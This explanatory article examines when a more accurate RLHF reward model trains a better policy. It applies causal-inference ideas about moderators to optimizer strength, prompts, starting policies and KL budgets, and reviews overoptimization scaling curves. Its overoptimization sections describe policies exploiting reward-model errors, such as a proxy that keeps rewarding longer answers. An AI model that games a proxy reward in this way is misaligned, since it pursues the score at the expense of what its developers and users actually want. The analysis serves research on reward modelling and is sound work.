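# When a More Accurate Reward Model Trains a Better Policy: Finding the Factors That Decide

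## Reward models, policies and four factors that may link them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its answers instead of on examples to copy. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to reproduce their comparisons as numerical scores, and the language model then trains to give answers that score well. Researchers call this language model the policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Experiments since 2022 have produced conflicting results on whether a reward model that agrees with people more often trains a better policy.

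*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with a higher benchmark score can train a worse policy. One reward model scores 72.9 out of 100 on the paper's benchmark and another scores 49.8. When each picks the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, the higher-scoring one does better, with an average of 56.4 on a set of standard tests against 48.0. When each is used to train that language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the lower-scoring one does better. Training starts from an average of 54.1 on a similar set of tests, and the higher-scoring reward model brings the policy to 54.5, while the lower-scoring one brings it to 60.2. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results correlate at 0.87. The link between benchmark scores and PPO results is much weaker across the 17 reward models that the team tried in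 PPO.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers to produce the starting policy. This policy can follow instructions, but the right tone, caution or amount of detail is hard to show in a single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Each judgment gives a preference pair, with a chosen and a rejected answer.

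To turn pairs into scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparing the raw scores of two reward models requires first putting them on a common scale.

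Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.31, and a tie gives 0.69. Even when the ranking is correct, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, reaching 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3. So this training favors wide margins as well as correct rankings.

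The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its lineage is the base model and training stage that its developers built it from. The policy also has a lineage, which may or may not match the reward model's.

### The training objective

In the last step the policy writes answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the answers that scored well. Without a brake, this can carry the policy far from anything in the reward model's training data, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective for each prompt as expected reward minus a coefficient times KL divergence:

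$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and increases as they become more different. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

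Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the starting policy gives each half the time. A policy that gives A 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8 and has moved 0.19 nats from the starting policy. A policy that gives A 99% of the time has moved 0.64 nats. At $\lambda = 1$, the 80% policy scores higher, 0.61 to 0.35. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the value in most of the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the 99% policy scores higher, 0.96 to 0.79.

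Liu and colleagues derive an exact solution to the objective. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, it gives A 73% of the time. An answer that the starting policy almost never gives becomes common only if its reward is very large or $\lambda$ is very small.

Before a run, a developer chooses the coefficient or a rule for when to stop, and this sets a KL budget, which is how far the policy is allowed to move. The KL divergence that the policy actually reaches is a separate quantity that results from the run and depends partly on the reward model.

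### Accuracy, and what it is measured on

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as some reference, often human labels. Razin and colleagues define it formally as the probability, over a stated distribution of answer pairs, that the difference between the reward model's two scores has the same sign as the difference between the two reference scores. Other researchers compare one good answer with several worse ones and count a success only when the good answer outscores them all. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines ranking accuracy this way. Most of *RewardBench 2* works this way too, with four answers per prompt, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs. Shang and colleagues note that accuracy is appealing partly because it requires only preference labels, which annotators can supply,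 and not the true reward.

An accuracy figure means little without knowing the prompts and answers used to measure it. For example, a reward model might give scores of 8, 9, 2 and 1 to four answers whose reference scores are 9, 8, 2 and 1. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. But its accuracy is zero on pairs from a strong policy that writes only the two good answers, and 100% on pairs from a weak policy that writes only the two bad ones. It also fails a test of the best answer against the other three, because it scores the second-best answer higher.

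Razin and colleagues point out that, during policy training, a reward model scores only the policy's current answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's prompts or answers are very different.

In their 2023 position paper *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra called the wider problem objective mismatch. They took the term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its environment and then acts on those predictions. In that setting, better predictions do not always bring better control. They argued that reward model training, policy training and final evaluation in RLHF have separate numerical targets. Practitioners tended to assume that progress on one target carried over to the others, but nobody had proved this. Lambert and Calandra also noted that reward models in practice often reach at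 most 60–75% accuracy on held-out preference data, and that nobody knew how much of the remainder was a source of mismatch. The paper explained where a mismatch could arise and left most of the measurement to later work.

### The gold reward

To tell whether a policy has improved, an experimenter needs a standard other than the reward model that trained it. Human judges are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000. Differences between policies are also often small, so a study that tracks quality through many training runs needs many labels.

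Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. The large model labels pairs of answers, smaller reward models train on those labels, and a policy trains against one of the smaller models. The large model then scores the policy's answers, and these scores, called the gold reward, count as the truth. The large model is cheap enough to use at every stage of a run, and the experimenters can generate as many training labels with it as they like.

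These experiments lose any direct measure of human judgment. If annotators' labels differ from what people want, the gold reward cannot reveal it, and Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so a small reward model might share the large one's mistakes and score better in the experiment than it would with people.

A gold reward can also be unreliable on the answers that matter. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained one for creative writing that agrees with the ordering by reader votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. People wrote those stories, so the 79% may not hold for stories by a policy trained for hundreds of steps to maximize a reward. Other experimenters, including Malik and colleagues, use standard test suites, which include mathematics and coding problems.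 Those problems have checkable answers, but the suites leave out much of what people use RLHF for. With either kind of reference, the gain is the increase in score from the starting policy to the trained one.

### Ways of optimizing against a reward model

Best-of-n involves no training. It samples $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. This still moves the output distribution away from the starting policy, by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers and only 5.9 for a thousand.

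Policy gradient methods change the policy itself by raising the probability of answers that score above a baseline and lowering the probability of those that score below it.

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to estimate the baseline, and clips each update so that the policy changes gradually.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does without that network. It samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the rest.
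- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 come out almost exactly the same.

Online DPO (direct preference optimization) needs only a verdict. The current policy writes two answers, the reward model picks the better one, $y^+$, over the worse one, $y^-$, and training lowers

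$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ plays the part of the penalty coefficient. At the start the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse brings it to 0.63. The reward model's margin between the two answers does not enter.

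### Four candidate factors

Four features of these set-ups could plausibly determine when a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Each is a possible moderator, meaning a factor fixed before training that changes the size or even the sign of accuracy's effect on the policy.

Optimizer strength is how hard the procedure searches for high scores. Best-of-16 only chooses among 16 answers from the starting policy. A long policy gradient run can produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and a few large reward model errors on those answers may affect the final policy more than the reward model's good average accuracy.

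The prompt distribution matters if a reward model ranks answers well on some prompts and badly on others. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, reports a similar problem. Of the prompt sets examined, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. But answers to HelpSteer3's broad, complex instructions were hard for the reward model to score consistently during training, and the final run used a different set.

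The starting policy determines which answers the reward model scores. A reward model's mistake about an answer the policy never gives is unlikely to do harm. A reward model may also give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's, which leaves the second policy little to learn from.

The KL budget limits how far training can move the policy from its starting point. Under a tight budget, an excellent reward model and a mediocre one may produce nearly the same policy, because neither can change it much. A looser budget lets both the reward model's accurate rankings and its errors affect the policy more. The budget overlaps with optimizer strength but is not a substitute for it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization.

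Published comparisons often change several of these factors together. The best-of-16 and PPO results of Malik and colleagues share a starting policy, but the best-of-16 answers respond to the test questions, while PPO trained on prompts from a separate preference dataset. Choosing among 16 answers also fixes the distance from the starting policy at 1.8 nats, whereas a PPO penalty leaves that distance free to vary. The two reward models, which score 72.9 and 49.8, come from different lineages, so they differ in more than accuracy. Attributing the reversal to the optimizer alone would therefore be a guess.

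## What it means for a factor to moderate an effect

To show that the optimizer produced the reversal in *RewardBench 2*, an experimenter would have to change only the optimizer and find that this changes the effect of the choice of reward model. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under different actions, has exact definitions for claims like this. Epidemiologists developed many of these definitions for medical treatments, which often help some patients more than others.

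### The effect of swapping reward models

Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be two reward models, and let $m$ be a training setting: an optimizer, a set of prompts, a starting policy and a KL budget. For any run in that setting, $Y(a_0)$ is the gain that the run would produce with $a_0$, and $Y(a_1)$ is the gain that it would produce with $a_1$. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one of them actually happens. The effect of swapping $a_0$ for $a_1$ in setting $m$ is the expected difference:

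$$\Delta(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid M = m\,\right]$$

The expectation averages over runs, which differ in their random seeds and in anything that the description of the setting leaves out.

In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins illustrate a causal effect with heart transplants in the family of Zeus. Zeus would die with a transplant and survive without one, but no doctor could observe both outcomes. In policy training, an experimenter can copy the starting policy and train one copy with each reward model. Chance still affects which answers each copy samples, so a good estimate takes several runs per reward model.

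A factor moderates the effect if $\Delta(m)$ changes when that factor changes. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, adds that the factor must not itself result from the treatment, which here is the choice of reward model. These invented gains give a simple case:

| Setting | Gain with $a_0$ | Gain with $a_1$ | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
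| Best-of-n | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Long training | 5 | 3 | −2 |

If half of each reward model's runs use best-of-n and half use long training, both reward models average a gain of 4.5. Someone who pooled the runs would see no effect, even though the swap changes the gain by 2 points in each setting, in opposite directions. The same cancellation occurs in Hernán and Robins's example, where ten of the 20 family members die whether everyone has a transplant or nobody does. Transplants raise deaths among the ten women from four to six and lower deaths among the ten men from six to four.

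The average effect is zero only because half the runs used best-of-n. It would be +1 if three quarters of them did, and −1 if one quarter did. Hernán and Robins conclude that a treatment's average effect generally depends on the mix of moderators in the population.

An estimate of an average effect can be badly wrong when the mix of cases is unrepresentative. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, simulated an experiment on code review in which AI assistance helped inexperienced reviewers most, and they were also the easiest to recruit. The simple difference between reviewers with and without assistance therefore greatly overestimated the average benefit across all developers. If reward models behaved as in the table, a literature made up mostly of best-of-n studies would make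 $a_1$ look better than it is for a lab planning a long training run.

### Observing a factor and setting it

VanderWeele separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Effect modification involves a single intervention. The experimenter assigns the reward model and checks whether its effect differs between settings that already differ for other reasons. Interaction involves two interventions, because the experimenter assigns the reward model and the other factor. If $Y(a,m)$ is the gain after setting both, there is interaction when

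$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,m_1) - Y(a_0,m_1)] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,m_0) - Y(a_0,m_0)]$$

VanderWeele describes a drug trial where the drug's effect on blood pressure depends on a gene that also influences hair color. The drug's effect therefore differs by hair color, which is effect modification. But hair color itself does not affect blood pressure, so there is no interaction between it and the drug, and dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works.

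Suppose a survey of published runs found that accurate reward models help large starting policies more than small ones. If labs with large policies also tend to use more varied prompts, the prompts might explain the whole difference. If so, a lab that switched to a larger policy but kept its narrow prompts would get no more benefit from an accurate reward model than before. Meta-regression, which relates the effects found in many studies to features of those studies, has this problem because nobody assigned the features.

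Interaction can also occur without effect modification. In a numerical example by VanderWeele, a weight-loss drug lowers children's weight by 12 units if researchers make every child exercise, and by 7 if they prevent exercise. Yet among children left to their own habits, the drug lowers weight by 10 units whether or not they exercise. The children who exercise also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug and exactly cancels the benefit of exercise. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation could easily make an important factor look minor.

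Whether a developer needs evidence of effect modification or of interaction depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, describe a housing program for homeless adults that reduces hospital stays more among those with part-time jobs. That finding is enough to decide whom to enroll first, but not to predict that finding people jobs would make the program work better, since employment might only be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, a developer with a fixed training setup can choose a reward model using evidence of effect modification from similar setups, but one who is considering changing the optimizer so that a better reward model trains a better policy needs evidence of interaction.

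The two claims coincide when the experimenter randomizes both factors, or accounts for everything that influences both the second factor and the outcome. Randomizing only the reward model is not enough. In *RewardBench 2*, the prompts and the distance from the starting policy changed along with the optimizer, so the reversal reflects an interaction with all of these changes together.

### Changes of size and changes of sign

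Whether a factor moderates an effect can depend on how one measures the outcome. Suppose that swapping reward models raises gold reward from 1 to 2 in one setting and from 3 to 4 in another. The effect is +1 in both, so the setting does not moderate it. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each gold reward into the probability of beating a fixed answer with a score of 0. The swap raises that probability from 73% to 88% in the first setting but only from 95% to 98% in the second, so on this scale the setting does moderate the effect, which is five times as large in the first.

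Taking ratios instead of differences can have the same result. VanderWeele and Knol describe a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. They show that if two factors affect an outcome, their effects must interact on at least one of these two scales. The claim that the optimizer "matters" for the effect of accuracy is therefore weak unless it comes with a scale. Ratios of gold reward are useless because the scores have no natural zero.

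Changes of sign are more robust, because if $a_1$ has a higher average than $a_0$ in one setting and a lower average in the other, the effect reverses whether one subtracts the averages or divides them. VanderWeele and Knol cite a trial of two breast cancer treatments, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without. Among patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, a larger share of those treated without tamoxifen were free of disease after three years. In every other group, the treatment with tamoxifen did better by the same measure.

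This robustness can fail if each answer's score is converted before averaging, because that can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose one policy's two answers score 0 and 5 and another's both score 2. The first policy has the higher average score, 2.5 to 2, but its average probability of beating a fixed answer with a score of 0 is 75%, against 88% for the second. A sign change in average gold reward may therefore not be a sign change in win rate.

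Sign changes also matter more for decisions. If a more accurate reward model always helps, but by different amounts, a developer who can afford it should use it everywhere. If it helps under best-of-n but hurts in long training, the developer should use different reward models for the two. VanderWeele and Knol describe a simple test for two groups, which computes a 90% confidence interval for the effect in each and accepts a sign change if one interval is entirely above zero and the other entirely below. Such a result rejects the hypothesis of no sign change at the 5% level. Applying the test to reward models requires repeating the pair of runs in each setting enough times to estimate the variation between runs.

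### Moderators, confounders and mediators

A confounder influences both which treatment a case receives and how the case turns out. The optimizer can be a confounder. If three of every four runs with $a_1$ in the table of invented gains use best-of-n, while three of every four with $a_0$ use long training, the pooled averages become 5.25 for $a_1$ and 4.75 for $a_0$. This half-point difference comes entirely from the uneven use of the optimizers. Comparing the reward models within each setting recovers the effects of +2 and −2. The optimizer is both a confounder and a moderator in this example, and splitting the data by optimizer handles both.

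A moderator differs from a mediator, which is something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. According to Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues in *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, moderators identify for whom and under what circumstances a treatment has different effects, while mediators identify why and how it has them.

The KL budget can be a moderator, while the KL divergence that a policy reaches can be a mediator, because the reward model influences it. For example, if the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the penalty coefficient is 1, a reward model that scores them 1 and 0 has an optimal policy 0.11 nats from the starting policy. A reward model that scores them 2 and 0 ranks them the same way, but its optimal policy is 0.33 nats away, three times as far.

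It may seem fairer to compare only policies that moved equally far. Invented results for two starting policies show what can go wrong:

| Starting policy | With $a_0$ | With $a_1$ | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | gain 6 at 10 nats | gain 7 at 20 nats | +1 |
| Q | gain 2 at 5 nats | gain 3 at 10 nats | +1 |

Switching from $a_0$ to $a_1$ adds a point for both policies. But a researcher who selects the runs that reached 10 nats compares policy P trained with $a_0$ to policy Q trained with $a_1$, and concludes that $a_1$ makes the policy 3 points worse. This happens because policy P moves away from its starting point easily and improves a lot with either reward model, while policy Q needed the more forceful $a_1$ to reach the same KL.

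*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains this bias with a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose a researcher compares students who took the class with students who didn't, but includes only those who have little interest in politics afterward. Those who took the class and remained uninterested are mostly the students least likely ever to vote, while the uninterested students who didn't take it are a more ordinary group. The class may then appear to lower turnout. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample does not remove it. Montgomery and colleagues found researchers making this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014.

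Comparing policies at equal KL is still valid if the experimenter imposes the equality, for example by training the same starting policy with each reward model and stopping both runs at 10 nats. A curve of gold reward against KL from a single starting policy gives nearly the same comparison, as long as the training schedule does not depend on the planned stopping point. But this only measures which reward model produces more gold reward at a fixed KL distance from the starting policy. It leaves out any advantage that $a_1$ has because it moves the policy further in the same number of steps. The comparison at equal distance is the one needed by a developer who must keep the policy close to its starting point, while a developer with a fixed number of training steps needs the full effect, including the part that works through distance.

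The usual safeguard is to measure possible moderators before treatment. In surveys, however, asking people about a subject beforehand can change how they respond to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the trade-off between this priming bias and the bias from measuring moderators after treatment. Policies do not have the priming problem, since scoring a policy's answers leaves its weights unchanged. Measuring early is not always sufficient, though. Reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's likely answers, can be measured before training, but it changes when one swaps the reward model. It is therefore part of what the swap does and cannot count as a moderator of the swap's effect.

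### Equal accuracy, different reward models

So far the treatment has been a swap between two particular reward models, but most of the debate concerns accuracy in general, and "raise accuracy from 70% to 80%" does not specify which models to swap. In an example from Hernán and Robins, Zeus would survive a transplant by Asclepios but die after one by Hygieia, so "the effect of a transplant on Zeus" is undefined until we specify the surgeon. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. It disappears if every version has the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance.

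That assumption is hard to defend for accuracy. One reward model might rank 80% of pairs correctly and make its mistakes on rare medical prompts. Another might also score 80% but consistently prefer longer answers. Over long training, the policy could exploit that preference on almost every prompt, whereas the medical mistakes might hardly affect it.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) examines what an analysis estimates when it replaces a detailed treatment, such as the exact number of minutes of exercise, with a coarse summary, such as "at least 30 minutes". If the analysis accounts for every common cause of the detailed treatment and the outcome, its result matches that of a randomized trial with two groups. Each person in the first group receives a version drawn at random from those that people above the threshold actually had, and each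 person in the second receives one drawn from those that people below it had. The "effect of accuracy" for reward models therefore compares a random draw from the 80% accurate models that researchers happened to test with a random draw from the 70% accurate ones.

The measured effect of accuracy then depends on which reward models a study includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 70% reward model gives a gain of 4. Among the 80% reward models, those that make medical mistakes give a gain of 7 and those that reward length give 3. A study with equal numbers of the two kinds finds that higher accuracy raises the average gain by 1. A study with three times as many of the length-rewarding kind finds no effect. The two studies could use identical optimizers, prompts, starting policies and budgets, so a search for the moderator that explains their disagreement would fail.

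Lineage adds confounding. A reward model built from a strong base model may be more accurate, and may also train better policies for reasons its benchmark accuracy does not capture. Controlling for lineage would help, but VanderWeele and Hernán warn that when the treatment is unclear, it is hard to know whether one has controlled for enough. They give the example of a study of 229 older adults in which greater loneliness predicted more symptoms of depression. Even if the analysis had adjusted for every confounder, the estimate would describe a trial that assigns people levels of loneliness, which nobody could realistically run.

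Hernán and Robins recommend describing the intervention until no important vagueness remains, so "the effect of weight loss" becomes the effect of a certain diet or exercise program. For reward models, "the effect of accuracy" could become the effect of doubling the number of preference pairs while keeping the base model and training recipe the same. This effect is less general, because adding labels may correct different mistakes than using a larger base model, even if both raise accuracy by the same amount. For combining data sources, *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires treatments to have matching definitions across sources, or at least versions whose differences do not affect the outcome. Two papers that each report a ten-point rise in accuracy meet that condition only if accuracy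 rose in the same way in both, or if the difference does not affect the trained policy.

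## How far the policy is optimized: the overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues come close to meeting that condition. They improved their reward models only by adding parameters or preference pairs, and kept the architecture and the source of the labels the same. They then optimized a policy against each reward model until well after gold reward had begun to fall, so their results cover a wide range of KL divergences.

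### The experiment

All the models came from the GPT-3 family. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for its instruction-following system InstructGPT. For each of 100,000 pairs of policy answers, it labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The smaller reward models, called proxies, ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained on 90% of these labels, and the rest served as a test set. Most runs optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using either best-of-n or PPO. The team shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a variance of one.

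One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the proxy's highest-scoring answer of 30,000 to this one had a gold score of 0.55.

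### The fitted curves

Averaged over many questions, gold reward follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues wrote it in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further movement reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where gold reward is $\beta d$. This curve's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so the team doubted that it holds for very small movements. They chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

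Gao and colleagues connected the coefficients to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the problem is noise. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average in gold reward. Selecting for higher proxy scores still raises the average gold reward, by half as much as the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot make gold reward fall. They attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer is often better, may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They linked noise to $\alpha$ and these failures on unfamiliar answers to $\beta$. If they are right, a reward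 model's accuracy on ordinary answers is more informative about $\alpha$ than about $\beta$.

For best-of-n, the team calculated the KL divergence with the standard formula, which comes from ranking all the starting policy's answers by score. A random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

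$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This assumes that the $n$ samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is, in general, only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can never move the policy by more than 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. For best-of-16, the error is less than 0.0005 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can be far off when most samples repeat the same short reply.

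### When two curves cross

With curves of this shape, the better of two reward models can depend on how far the policy moves. Suppose reward model A has $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.10$, and reward model B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$. These coefficients are invented. The best-of-n formula gives:

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
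| 1.8 (best-of-16) | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.50 (peak) | 2.75 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.60 | 3.20 (peak) |

A is better up to 16 nats, and B beyond that. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach 16 nats, so A would be better in a best-of-n study at any practical number of samples.

The reward models in the 2022 experiment do not show this reversal. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Two such curves meet only where $\log d = 0$, at 1 nat, which is close to the region where Gao and colleagues distrusted the formula. Beyond that point, the larger proxy always gives more gold reward. For best-of-n, $\beta$ also falls with size, so a crossing would require $\alpha$ to fall too. Gao and colleagues described no crossing and found that larger proxies gave better gold scores overall.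 A crossing did occur late in one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons of generative judges.

Among these reward models, distance still changes how much a better one helps, but not whether it helps. If two PPO curves have the same $\alpha$, the larger proxy's lead is $(\beta_{\text{small}} - \beta_{\text{large}})\, d \log d$, which is about 17 times as large at 100 nats as at 4 nats.

More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

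Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss might hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or the amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. If it were generally true, the problem of multiple versions of treatment would largely disappear. But all these proxies learned from the same gold model and belonged to the same family, so their mistakes were probably more alike than those of reward models from different labs.

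### Optimizers, KL penalties and policy size

PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n because each step changes the policy left by the previous step. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may be unrelated to reward, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimizers. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO initially needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. So a reward model's results at 10 nats of best-of-n do not predict its results at 10 nats of PPO.

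Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the team added penalties of different strengths, gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score without measurably raising gold reward. The team warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

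If a penalty works like early stopping, it should do harm when training would otherwise stop before the peak. Raychev and colleagues found a pattern like this in online DPO, where they varied the coefficient $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to its starting point. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the curves.) They rated policies through pairwise comparisons under their gold evaluator. In the runs with recorded KL divergences, the peak rating was 357 at the largest $\beta$, 0.1, and 1,122 at the smallest, 0.002. None of the values was low enough to show where reducing $\beta$ begins to hurt.

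Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern with judges that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Policies with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and those with 4 billion around step 320, while two smaller policies were near their peak when the records ended at about step 460. The first study measured KL divergence from the starting policy and the second counted training steps, so they could both be right if larger policies diverge faster. In the 2022 experiment, however, the larger policy had diverged less after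 the same number of steps.

### How much distance the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

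$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit comes from the budget, because moving the mean of a normal distribution by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ uses $K$ nats of KL divergence. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about any others. The best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

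If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons can support a budget of 7.1 nats and a gain of at most $3.8\sigma$. With 500 times as many comparisons, the budget is 13.3 nats and the maximum gain is $5.2\sigma$. At the 1.8 nats of best-of-16, the limit is $1.9\sigma$ in both cases. More data therefore raises the limit only if the policy can move far enough to use it. These are upper limits, and a reward model trained on little data may fall well short of them even at small distances.

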